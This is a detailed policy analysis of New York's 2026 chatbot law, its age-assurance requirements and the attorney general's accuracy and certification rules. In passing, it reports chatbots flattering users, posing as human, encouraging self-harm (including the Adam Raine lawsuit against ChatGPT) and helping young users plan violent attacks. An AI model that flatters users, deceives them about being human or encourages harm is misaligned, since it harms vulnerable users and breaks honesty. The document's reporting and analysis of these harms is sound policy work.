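# Age checks under New York's 2026 chatbot law and the objection that adults must prove their age

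## The law, the dispute and New York's earlier rules, 2024 to 2025

New York's chatbot law of 2026 limits what conversational AI systems may do with users under 18. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, S9051-B, on 28 October 2026 and that the Senate's bill page lists it as chapter 368. The law adds Article 48 to the state's General Business Law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, an operator (whoever provides a chatbot to a user) may not give anyone in New York any of twelve kinds of restricted feature unless it has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a minor. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) calls these "unsafe AI companion features". They include posing as a human, flattering the user, drawing on personal matters from an earlier session and promoting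 self-harm.

Hochul presented the law as a response to "tragic incidents" involving children and chatbots. Her office cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month (Gioino, 2026, *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*).

Reclaim The Net, a site that campaigns on speech and privacy, attacked the law on 9 November 2026, arguing that it makes adults prove their age and amounts to a speech code for software. Both objections are plausible at first sight, because the age condition applies to every user in the state, including adults, and nine of the twelve restricted features consist of generating a particular kind of output. The strength of the objections depends partly on what counts as proof of age and partly on two older New York laws that the legislature built on.

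### Age assurance and its three kinds

Age assurance is any way of finding out whether a user is an adult or a minor. New York recognises three kinds: estimation, inference and verification. *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, describes how the state uses each term.

Age estimation means judging a person's likely age from a physical or behavioural trait. A common example is software that guesses a user's age from a selfie, without needing to know who the person is. The software is better at placing people in broad age bands than in narrow ones, and it has difficulty telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, according to *Unpacking Age Assurance* (2026), a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank.

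Age inference means concluding that someone is an adult from other verified facts. For example, someone who has used the same email address with a mortgage broker or a credit card company is probably over 18, according to Biometric Update's *How we talk when we talk about age assurance*. The user may only have to type in the address.

Age verification confirms age from an identity document or an official record. The user photographs a driving licence or passport, and often takes a live photo so that software can match their face to the document. This is the most direct of the three methods and reveals the most about the user.

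These categories overlap somewhat. The digital-rights group EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation) counts watching what a user likes and posts as estimation, while FPF puts account activity under inference. In New York, a behavioural trait can support estimation and existing activity on a platform can support inference, so the same data might count as either. EFF treats the old tick-box, where users simply declare that they are 18, as the weakest form of age assurance, but Yoti, a company that sells age checks, does not count it as age assurance at all.

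Operators often use these methods in sequence. FPF gives the example of Miles, a 16-year-old who wants to switch on features for players aged 16 and over in an online game. He takes a selfie, and the system estimates his age. Because the estimate carries some error, the system adds a three-year buffer on each side of the threshold, so anyone with an estimated age between 13 and 19 must pass a further check. Miles falls inside that range and has no driving licence, so he can connect a bank account or a school record, or a parent can vouch for him. The same buffer around a threshold of 18 would run from 15 to 21. A 45-year-old would normally pass with a selfie, while a 20-year-old would quite likely face a second check, so the burden falls most heavily on the youngest adults.

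People still say "age verification" when they mean any of the three. One reason is that most people have had to prove their age to buy alcohol, and the press has carried the phrase over to websites, as Yoti's *Age verification vs age assurance* (2025) points out. For example, PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation restricting social media* (2026), published in July, said that platforms must "verify" ages by government ID, by image or video, or by cross-checking email addresses and phone numbers, which is roughly one example of each kind. Legislators also used "age determination", "age verification" and "age assurance" interchangeably within a single paragraph of the findings that open New York's 2024 law on social media feeds.

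EFF uses the broad term on purpose. It argues that most age mandates end up requiring hard identifiers such as an ID or a credit card, that users whom an estimation system misjudges get pushed to a document check anyway, and that softer words hide this. The warning is fair for people near the age threshold, but the broad term blurs a distinction that matters for the New York dispute. A selfie counts as proving your age if that means submitting to some kind of check, but not if it means showing documents. Under the second meaning, the objection depends on whether adults have a realistic way to avoid a document check.

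### The SAFE for Kids Act of June 2024

Article 48 of the General Business Law refers operators to the age-check methods permitted under Article 45, better known as the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, and has no list of its own. Hochul signed that Act on 20 June 2024, according to her office's press release, published by Orleans Hub as *Governor signs legislation to restrict addictive social media* (2024). She told CBS News at the time that algorithms were holding children captive.

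The Act covers social media, not chatbots. It mainly regulates personalised feeds. The New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023) defines such a feed as a stream of users' posts that a platform selects or ranks using information associated with the user or the user's device. For example, an app serves a personalised feed if it records how long someone watches dieting videos and then shows them more. The definition excludes search results, private messages and posts from accounts the user follows, provided the platform does not rank those posts using other personal data. The Act applies only to platforms on which personalised feeds are a significant part of the service.

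Those platforms may not provide a personalised feed to a New York user unless they have determined that the user is not a minor or have obtained a parent's consent. They also may not send a minor notifications about such a feed between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. A minor keeps access to everything else, and the platform may not degrade the service or raise its price because it cannot show that user the feed.

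This law about children reaches adults because, by default, a platform may not show the feed to anybody in the state. It can turn the feed on for a particular person only with a parent's consent or after using "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" to determine that the person is not a covered minor. The Act defines a covered minor as someone the platform has actual knowledge is under 18, meaning that it knows this and doesn't merely have reason to suspect it. On its own, that definition would give platforms a reason never to ask users' ages, but the duty to use these methods prevents them from avoiding the question. The Act also gives some protection to adults who get an uncertain result, because a platform that has run a compliant check without finding that the user is a minor may presume that the user is an adult until it learns otherwise.

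The legislature left the choice of methods to the attorney general, Letitia James. It told her to weigh, among other things, each platform's size and resources, the cost and effectiveness of available techniques, and their effect on users. She also had to set accuracy levels and identify several methods, including at least one that "either does not rely solely on government issued identification" or lets the user stay anonymous to the platform. Platforms must delete the information they collect for the check immediately afterwards and may not use it for anything else, except where other laws require them to keep it.

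Because of the "or" in that clause, a method could qualify even if an outside company inspects the user's passport, as long as the company tells the platform only that the user is an adult and the user stays anonymous to the platform. Read strictly, the clause guarantees adults a way to avoid giving their ID to the platform, but not a way to avoid showing ID at all. The legislators' findings go further, expecting a range of methods that all New Yorkers could use and none that require government identification "that many New Yorkers do not possess". Such findings guide the reading of a statute but carry less weight than its operative text.

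James's office published draft rules on 15 September 2025, which WAMC's *TikTok, Instagram may request selfie to verify age under proposed NY rules* (2025) described as an indication of how platforms could comply. In its comments on the draft, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a privacy group, urged her to make clear that the Act does not require age assurance as a condition of using a platform. EPIC wanted platforms to turn off personalised feeds and night notifications for everyone by default and to determine a user's age only when that user asks to turn them on. Under this reading, an adult who is content with a chronological feed would never have to go through an age check, and the platform would collect less data. The argument would apply to chatbots only if an operator can turn off the restricted features and still offer a chatbot that adults want to use.

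The legislature set the SAFE for Kids Act to take effect 180 days after the attorney general issued the necessary rules. She finished them in July 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Safe For Kids Act* page now gives the effective date as 25 January 2027. Article 48 takes effect 24 days earlier, on 1 January. New York will therefore apply age-check methods borrowed from the Act to chatbots before the Act binds any social media platform, and Article 48 includes an interim standard for that situation.

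### The companion safeguards law of 2025

New York enacted its first chatbot rules in the state budget of May 2025, as Article 47 of the General Business Law. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee and later sponsored S9051-B, had introduced the bills behind them. The rules took effect on 5 November 2025 and made New York the first state to require safeguards of this kind, according to Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*.

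This companion safeguards law requires an operator to have a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and to refer that user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The operator must also tell users, in speech or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. It must do so at the start of an interaction, though this opening notice need not appear more than once a day, and at least every three hours while a conversation continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

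The law applies to a fairly narrow class of product. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces its definition of an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by doing three things together: remembering earlier sessions and preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes customer service bots and tools "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could argue that its product qualifies as such a tool. Article 48 is much broader and covers almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation.

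The companion safeguards law does not mention minors or require operators to learn anyone's age. Its five sections, listed on the New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) page, cover definitions, the suicide protocol, the notices, enforcement and severability (what survives if a court strikes down a part). It defines a "user" as any person who uses an AI companion for personal use within the state. The omission of age was deliberate, or at least consistent with how the sponsor saw the problem. In *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*, Gonzalez (2025) spoke of vulnerable people "of all ages" who turn to companion chatbots for someone to talk to.

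Under the 2025 law, a 15-year-old and a 50-year-old get the same reminder and the same hotline number, so the operator doesn't need to tell them apart. Operators need to do so only when a legislature sets different rules for children, and even then the law can avoid requiring a check of every user. According to lawyers at Fox Rothschild, most companion chatbot laws apply their protections for minors only where the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is under 18. Article 48 shifts the burden towards checking age first. It leaves the 2025 law in force, so adults who pass an age check will still receive the reminders.

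### The First Amendment and levels of scrutiny

Opponents of laws like these usually sue under the First Amendment, as the technology trade group NetChoice has done against the SAFE for Kids Act. The amendment protects speech against government restriction, and courts have long held that this includes receiving information and speaking anonymously. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and most laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny is a looser test that many laws survive. It requires an important state interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

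The level of scrutiny a court applies can decide a case. In June 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. In *netchoice*, a collection of their posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis object that the decision effectively overturned earlier rulings. They had warned that the reasoning would probably extend beyond adult content.

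## January to June 2026: how the age check was written into the bill

Senator Gonzalez introduced S9051 on 27 January 2026, less than three months after the state's companion safeguards law took effect. Unlike that law, the bill required operators to check users' ages, using methods permitted under the SAFE for Kids Act, before providing restricted features. The legislature rewrote much of the bill over the next four months, but this requirement changed only in the name of the product it covered.

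The Internet and Technology Committee, which Gonzalez chairs, approved the bill on 25 February, and the Finance Committee approved it on 28 April. The votes were 7 to 0 and 20 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026). Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the matching Assembly bill, A10379, on 3 March.

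### The supporters' case

Gonzalez developed the bill with Attorney General James's office and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families and campaigns for children's safety online. James's office was also still writing the age-check rules that the bill relied on. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez said there was "already overwhelming evidence" that chatbots expose too many children to inappropriate and dangerous content. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said that nobody under 18 should use unsafe companion chatbots and that "strong, privacy-protective age assurance measures" would help keep them away.

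The same press release said operators could not require users to share government ID. But the bill only required operators to offer at least one method that either did not rely solely on government ID or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. An outside company could still ask for a passport, as under the similar clause in the SAFE for Kids Act.

The best-known case behind the bill was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT. His mother, Maria Raine, was on the Senate floor on 12 May when Gonzalez told the chamber his story. She also met with legislators about the bill that week, according to the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymembers Steve Otis and Michaelle Solages* (2026).

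ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, so the Raine case gave supporters a reason to go beyond apps sold as companions. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet for legislators, argued that even more young people use general-purpose chatbots than use companions, and that general-purpose chatbots can cause the same types of harm. For example, a student might start by asking for help with homework, move on to personal problems and come to treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend. If the fact sheet is right, a law limited to companion apps would miss much of the problem. The drawback of the broader approach is that many more adults use products subject to the age check.

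### What the Common Sense survey measured

The fact sheet also relied on Common Sense's own survey, the one Hochul's office later cited. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It drew 719 from a randomly sampled panel and 341 from a non-random one, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025).

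The headline figures, 72% for any use of an AI companion and 52% for use at least a few times a month, don't measure harm. The 72% includes teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity as well as those who talk to one every night. In the same survey, 34% of the teenagers who used companions said that something the chatbot said or did had made them uncomfortable, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The fact sheet gave this as one-third of teens without saying that it applied only to users. As a share of all the teenagers surveyed, it is at most about a quarter. Discomfort is also much less serious than the self-harm that motivated the bill.

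The survey may also overstate use. It defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters" that people can text or talk with whenever they want. That included ChatGPT when a teenager used it as a friend, but not when they used it for homework. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey, told Education Week (2025) that the high percentage made him wonder whether some teenagers had confused companions with chatbots in general, but he still thought that a lot of teenagers were probably using companions.

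The survey supports the claim that many minors use chatbots as companions, which is a reason to have some rules. It can't show which of the restricted features cause harm or whether checking ages would reduce that harm.

### The Business Council's objections

The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, set out the most detailed case against the bill in a memo dated 9 May, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It argued that the bill would make all users, "including adults", verify their age before using standard AI functions. It said operators would have to collect sensitive data about everyone, creating privacy and security risks that might outweigh the protection for children. The Council also thought that a universal check contradicted the bill's "actual knowledge" definition of a covered minor. It pointed out that neither New York's companion safeguards law nor California's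 companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to check every user.

The Council accurately described who would face a check under the original bill, which was the version it was addressing. The bill's restricted features included a chatbot's use of "I", "my" and "me" to describe itself. The Council gave the example of a shopping assistant that says "I found three options for you". Almost every chatbot talks like this, so an operator would have had to retrain its product to avoid these words or check the age of every user in New York. The phrase "age verification wall" was less accurate, because the bill also allowed operators to estimate or infer age, so an adult might have passed with a selfie or an email address.

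The Council's other main concern was education. The bill had no exemption for schools, libraries or tutoring services. The Council argued that students from poorer households, who may use AI tools in place of a private tutor, would lose the most if operators withdrew or restricted those tools. Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP's New York State Conference, a supporter of the bill, said in Gonzalez's press release that chatbots could be "powerful learning supports" when no teacher or parent is available.

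However, the bill did not ban minors from using chatbots. A student could keep using an AI tutor that lacked the restricted features, so what minors lost would depend on whether operators removed those features or shut minors out. The Council offered no evidence about which they would choose. Its argument is stronger for particular features, especially memory. The bill restricted the use of health information or personal matters that a user had shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. A reading tutor would probably have to ask a dyslexic child about their dyslexia again in each new session.

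In its memo, the Council also objected to a provision that let injured people sue and seek punitive damages. If a user harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would presume the chatbot had contributed unless the defendant proved otherwise. The Council preferred to leave enforcement to the attorney general. It also complained that the bill made companies that only develop AI models liable for decisions by operators they could not control.

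### How the text changed

The Senate amended the bill twice, on 11 May and 1 June, and reprinted it each time with a new letter. The table compares the original bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), with the A and B prints. The Assembly's letters are one ahead because Bores had already amended his bill in March, so A10379-C has the same text as S9051-B.

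| | Original, 27 January | A print, 11 May | B print, 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product covered | "Advanced chatbot" | "Advanced chatbot" | "Covered AI companion" |
| Flattery | Restricted if put ahead of the user's safety | Restricted in all cases | Restricted in all cases |
| "I", "my" and "me" | Restricted | Not listed | Not listed |
| Who can sue | Injured people and the attorney general | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
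| Age check without ID, or anonymous to the operator | Operator must always offer at least one | Same as original | Article 48 requires one only until rules are in effect |
| Start date | 180 days after becoming law | 180 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The New York State Senate's A print removed the right to sue and the restriction on pronouns, two of the provisions the Business Council had attacked in a memo dated two days earlier. The timing doesn't prove that the memo caused the changes. Removing the pronoun restriction mattered for adults because an operator could now offer an ordinary conversational chatbot without automatically triggering the age check.

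Another amendment had the opposite effect, broadening the restriction on flattery. The original bill restricted outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". The A print dropped the reference to safety, so telling a student that a mediocre essay is brilliant could count even if it puts nobody at risk. It also made flattery a separate restricted feature, whereas the original had listed it as one way of simulating companionship. These changes made it harder to build a chatbot with no restricted features and left more room for dispute about what "flattery" covers.

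The B print replaced "advanced chatbot" with "covered AI companion" throughout, which makes the law sound narrower than it is. The core of the definition is still a generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" to what users type or say. The new definition includes the companions covered by the 2025 law but is not limited to them.

Some changes in the B print narrowed the bill. They removed liability for companies that only develop chatbots, and exempted chatbots that are provided solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance and cannot respond on other topics. A coding tool that refuses every other subject might qualify for the exemption, but a general assistant used for coding would not.

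The A print did not change the age-check sections, but the B print rewrote one of them. Earlier Senate versions had required every operator to offer at least one age check that did not rely solely on government ID or that kept the user anonymous to the operator. The B print made this part of the interim standard, which applies to the extent that the attorney general's rules are not in effect. The standard also requires an operator to offer more than one method, guard against circumvention and limit the information it keeps. The operator may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult.

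The interim standard also drops the word "solely". Under the earlier wording, a check that combined a driving licence with a live selfie arguably did not rely solely on government ID. Under the new wording, that check can't count as the ID-free option because it clearly relies on government ID. This is an improvement for adults who don't want to show a document, but the clause still lets an operator offer an anonymous method instead of an ID-free one. Once the interim standard stops applying, adults depend on the similar clause in the SAFE for Kids Act, which still contains "solely", and on whatever the attorney general's rules require.

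The B print's fixed start date made the interim standard more important because it put the law into effect before the SAFE for Kids Act. Under the earlier provision, the law would have taken effect 180 days after Hochul signed it on 28 October, which was 26 April 2027, three months after that Act.

### Passage and the Assembly debate

The Senate passed the B print without debate on 4 June by 60 votes to 0, with one senator absent and two excused. The New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2026) shows that Gonzalez was out of the room when the bill came up and explained her vote later in the session. She spoke about Adam Raine and cited the Center for Countering Digital Hate's finding that eight in ten AI chatbots would regularly help young users plan violent attacks. The B print had removed "substantial physical harm to others" from the restricted features three days earlier,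 so the bill no longer addressed that danger directly. She did not mention the age check.

On the day of the Senate vote, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, was still asking legislators to set the bill aside. The letter from CCIA (2026) quoted the original flattery clause, which the Senate had replaced more than three weeks earlier. It did not object to age checks themselves, but it asked for the age limit to be 13 instead of 18, in line with the federal children's privacy law. That would have considerably eased the burden on adults, because with a three-year buffer around the threshold, only people estimated to be between 10 and 16 would need a further check, and few adults look that young. Teenagers like Adam Raine would also have lost the bill's protection.

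The Assembly passed the bill unanimously on 5 June. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026), Bores said the bill had faced significant opposition from technology and business groups, but that legislators could not keep telling parents they weren't taking their children's safety seriously.

Unlike the senators, Assembly members asked about the age check on the floor. They pressed Bores on how a company could find out that a user was a minor without government ID. He answered that the bill relied on the attorney general's continuing work on the rules and set out alternatives in case the rules were not ready. He added that at least one of the methods "cannot be reliant on government ID", according to Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors* (2026). That account is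 an AI-generated summary that misspells Bores's name and gives the wrong start date, so the quotation may not be exact.

If Bores did put it that way, he went further than the text. The B print requires operators to offer either a method that does not rely on government ID or one that keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and they can choose which. A sponsor's statement can help a court interpret an unclear clause, but the "either" and "or" wording here is fairly clear. Gonzalez's press release had given a similar assurance in January, so legislators may have believed they were voting for a firmer guarantee than the bill contained.

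Members also asked about household devices. Bores compared the requirement to separate user accounts, explaining that it depends on who is using the chatbot, not who downloaded it or set it up. On that reading, a father who passes an age check on a shared speaker does not unlock the restricted features for his 12-year-old daughter, and his wife may need to pass her own check.

Hochul's office said only that she would review the bill, and she did not sign it for almost five months. In the meantime, James finished the SAFE for Kids rules that the age check depends on.

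## July 2026: the attorney general's standards for age checks

James and Hochul released the final rules under the SAFE for Kids Act on 28 July 2026, less than eight weeks after the legislature passed the chatbot bill. James's office wrote them for social media platforms, but Article 48 also accepts the methods they permit. The Act had left open how often a check may go wrong and whether adults would always have a way to pass without showing ID.

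The rules do not prescribe a technology. According to ZwillGen, a platform may use estimation, inference or verification, provided that an accredited outside body tests and certifies each method every year. The platform may run the check itself. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Implementation of the New York SAFE for Kids Act* (2026), a notice that the certifier issued a week before the release, explains how platforms can get their own checks approved. Vielkind (2026), in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, therefore seems to overstate the requirement in reporting that large platforms must use third-party systems to document age.

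### From the first check to the deletion of data

The platform decides which methods to offer. EPIC, a privacy group, urged James in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) to require at least two in every case, because people differ in what they are able and willing to use. The final rules generally do not go that far, according to *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* (2026) by Amy Winecoff of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy. A platform could offer only a selfie check, but if it offers a check that relies on government ID, it generally has to add at least one that does not.

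Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, reports that at least one way to appeal must also not require government ID. This goes further than the Act, under which an anonymous passport check by an outside company could have been enough. It is also close to what Bores told the Assembly about the chatbot bill.

The 2025 draft contained a possible exception. In *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, comments for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Rescorla and Cooper (2025) pointed out that a platform could meet the ID-free requirement with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing their age or identity. If the proof drew on a driving licence stored in the user's phone, the platform would never see the licence, but the user would still need to have one.

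A check can class the user as an adult, class them as a minor or return an inconclusive result. Under the draft, a result was inconclusive if the method could not give an age or an age status even though the user had supplied everything requested and the software had detected no attempt to cheat. An email check on a newly created address might be inconclusive, for example. The platform can then try another method. Kelley Drye's *AGs Fight To Keep Kids SAFE* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft, describes a "waterfall" of checks designed to burden the user as little as possible.

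If every method the platform offers gives an inconclusive result, the platform may presume that the user is an adult unless it has actual knowledge that they are a minor. According to PRIVO's *New York’s SAFE for Kids Act*, a summary by a company that sells age checks, at least one of the methods must also meet the "total accuracy minimum", which limits how often a method may fail to give an answer about a minor.

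Suppose a platform offers only an email check and a selfie check. A 60-year-old woman with a new email address and a poor camera gets no clear result from either, so the platform may treat her as an adult. If the platform also offers a document check and she refuses to show her passport, her refusal probably doesn't count as an inconclusive result, because she never supplied a document. According to Winecoff, she can appeal instead. So where a platform offers a document check, adults who cannot or will not use it seem to depend more on the appeal than on the presumption of adulthood.

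An adult whom a method classes as a minor can also appeal, but an ID-free route may not work for them. Rescorla and Cooper warned that under the draft a platform could offer an ID-free method that rejected many adults and then fall back on a document check. The appeal reduces that risk only if its own ID-free route works better than the first check.

Platforms may collect only the minimum data they need for an age check, and they can meet the Act's requirement to delete it immediately afterward by de-identifying it instead, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026). James kept the draft's de-identification option despite EPIC's objection that researchers have repeatedly linked supposedly anonymous data back to individuals.

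Inside Privacy reports that platforms must keep some details of an age check for at least five years, including its date, the method that worked and the user's age status. They must also keep monthly totals for each method. A file might therefore show that someone passed a selfie check on 3 February without containing the selfie. The records that platforms must keep also include "information collected for compliance with these requirements", which is hard to reconcile with immediate deletion unless that phrase excludes the selfies and documents.

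The trade group NetChoice objected in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that every user must hand over sensitive identifying information, creating a new target for breaches. This overstates what some users have to provide. An adult who passes with an email address gives up fairly little, and a platform that follows the rules should not keep a passport scan. But users cannot easily confirm that a company has deleted their data, so Rescorla and Cooper wanted James to require zero-knowledge proofs once phone makers support them, which would make privacy depend less on trusting the platform.

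### The error limits

The rules limit false acceptances, meaning minors whom a method wrongly classes as adults, and the limit varies by age. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives the final figures. The last column shows them as numbers of children.

| Age of minor | Highest permitted false acceptance rate | Out of 1,000 minors of that age, up to |
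|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 8 to 13 | 1% | 10 |
| 14 to 15 | 2% | 20 |
| 16 | 8% | 80 |
| 17 | 15% | 150 |

These rates exclude inconclusive results and users who fail or refuse to supply the requested data. Biometric Update's *New York’s proposed age assurance rules ‘clearest and smartest’ to emerge* shows the same five ceilings in the 2025 draft, so James did not change them after the public consultation.

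The ceilings rise with age because a 17-year-old is much harder to tell from an adult than a 10-year-old is. Even the 15% ceiling is hard for selfie checks to meet. Rescorla and Cooper noted that the best algorithms in a US government evaluation had more than a 25% chance of estimating a 17-year-old's age as 18 or over. A platform can lower that rate by widening the buffer around the threshold, but then more young adults will fail the check.

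A looser ceiling near 18 helps young adults because it allows a smaller buffer. Andy Lulham of Verifymy, which sells email-based checks, similarly told Biometric Update that the ceilings for 16- and 17-year-olds were "pragmatic" and that making checks easy for adults should also be a priority.

A method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to circumvent it, such as holding a photo of a parent up to the camera. The draft had the same figure. The figure is less precise than it looks because, as Winecoff points out, a detection rate depends on which tricks the testers try and how often they try each. Software that catches every printed photo but misses every deepfake would score 98% in a test with 98 photos and two deepfakes, but 50% in a test with equal numbers of each.

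Pursuing a high detection rate could also reduce adults' privacy. Rescorla and Cooper cited virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make someone in New York appear to be in another state. To detect VPN use, a platform might have to collect detailed location data from users' devices. Rescorla and Cooper recommended that platforms instead document the steps they take against the most common ways around age checks. Winecoff later made a similar recommendation for future rules elsewhere.

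The total accuracy minimum stops platforms from relying only on methods that return an inconclusive result for almost everyone. Such a method would rarely class a minor as an adult, so it could easily meet the ceilings on false acceptance, and the platform could then presume that all users with inconclusive results were adults. Rescorla and Cooper explain that the draft minimum applied the same five ceilings to false acceptances and inconclusive results combined, and that each platform had to offer at least one method that met it. For that method, no more than 15% of 17-year-olds could be classed as adults or get an inconclusive result. The final rules retain the measure, and Inside Privacy lists it among the things that certification covers.

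Certification also covers false rejections, encryption and the deletion of data. Platforms must keep the test results, reports and certificates for at least ten years, twice as long as the records of individual checks. In July, the Age Check Certification Scheme described itself as the only accredited body offering certification against the two technical standards named in the proposed rules, ISO/IEC 27566 and IEEE 2089.1.

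NetChoice complained that annual testing would burden smaller services most. It also pointed out that James's announcement quoted praise from the certifier, Yoti and the age-check industry's trade association, all of which profit from the rules. Their financial interest is a good reason to discount their praise, but it doesn't show that the standards are bad. Winecoff, whose institute wanted stricter protection for adults, also counted independent certification among the rules' strengths.

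### No limit on false rejections

The rules require certifiers to measure false rejections, meaning adults whom a method wrongly classes as minors, but do not limit them. Winecoff's main criticism is that this gives platforms an incentive to choose methods more likely to turn adults away.

An example shows how uneven the limits are. Suppose 1,000 17-year-olds and a million adults take the same check. The standards allow up to 150 of the 17-year-olds to pass. A method that wrongly rejects 5% of adults would stop 50,000 of them and could still be certified, as could one that wrongly rejects 20% and stops 200,000. The 5% and 20% rates are assumptions for illustration, and companies' actual error rates vary widely by method and age.

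The total accuracy minimum does not limit how many adults are wrongly classed as minors, because the draft's definition counts only minors who pass or get no answer. In principle, software that classed every user as a minor would satisfy both accuracy limits. No platform would want to use it, since every adult would lose the personalised feed. James's office decided against a cap on wrongly classed adults for roughly this reason. According to Rescorla and Cooper, the draft's explanatory text argued that platforms already have an incentive to let through as many eligible users as possible.

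Rescorla and Cooper did not think this incentive was enough. Each extra method costs money and complicates the system, so a platform might accept losing some adults who are hard to classify. They proposed a limit on the share of users who fail every method on offer, which would have made the platform responsible for the whole process. But they left the percentage blank, acknowledging that there was too little evidence from large-scale use to choose one. That gives some support to James's decision to measure first, although it doesn't explain why she couldn't set a provisional limit and revise it later.

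The draft also left it unclear what happens to adults who fall within the buffer. If a platform requires an estimated age of 21 and a 20-year-old's selfie produces an estimate of 19, the platform could treat the result as inconclusive or class the user as a minor. Rescorla and Cooper thought the examples in the draft pointed to the second reading, and asked James to adopt the first. Only inconclusive results can lead to the presumption of adulthood, so on the second reading the 20-year-old would have to pass another method or appeal.

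Adults could not learn much about their overall chances of passing from a cap on each method's error rate. Suppose a platform offers two methods, each with a false rejection rate of 5%, and lets anyone who fails the first try the second. If the errors are independent, only 0.25% of adults fail both, or 2,500 in a million. But minors also get a second attempt. If each method accepts 15% of 17-year-olds, nearly 28% of them would pass at least one, even though both methods meet the ceiling. In practice the errors probably overlap, since a young-looking 19-year-old is also likely to have a short financial history. A second method would then help fewer adults than this example suggests. Winecoff therefore wants future rules to require testing of the complete system as well as its parts.

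Adults also cannot find out which services reject the most people. Certification reports must include false rejection rates, but the rules do not require anyone to publish them. Winecoff notes that the results will stay with the companies, their auditors and the attorney general's office, so outside researchers will have little evidence to judge whether the rules work.

### Parts that do not plainly fit a chatbot

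James's argument about incentives is weaker for chatbots. A social media platform that rejects an adult must withhold the personalised feed, which may be the main thing that keeps people using the service. A chatbot operator might keep an adult as a customer while withholding only the restricted features. The penalties also encourage caution. The chatbot law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, compared with $5,000 under the SAFE for Kids Act, and sets none for wrongly rejecting an adult.

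Some of the rules have no obvious use for chatbots. One covers a platform if users spend at least 20% of their time on personalised feeds, measured over six months. Article 48 has its own definition of a covered chatbot, so operators do not need this test. The draft also exempted smaller platforms, according to EPIC, but Article 48 has no exemption based on size. A small chatbot company could therefore need a certified age check when a social media company of the same size would not.

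The detailed provisions on parental consent don't carry over either, because Article 48 has no parental consent route. A 17-year-old whose parents agree can have a personalised feed but not a chatbot with the restricted features. Under the SAFE for Kids Act, someone who skips the age check can still use the platform without the personalised feed. Article 48 doesn't require operators to offer a version of their chatbot without the restricted features, so an operator could shut out anyone who declines the check, including adults.

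It is also uncertain whether the presumption of adulthood and the appeal apply to chatbots. Article 48 refers to "methods that are permissible" under the SAFE for Kids Act and its rules. An operator could argue that a method is permissible only with the safeguards the rules attach to it, including the appeal. Another could reply that an appeal is not a method of determining age. The case for applying the presumption is somewhat stronger, because Article 48 shares the Act's actual-knowledge definition of a covered minor. James could settle both points, since Article 48 allows her to write further rules.

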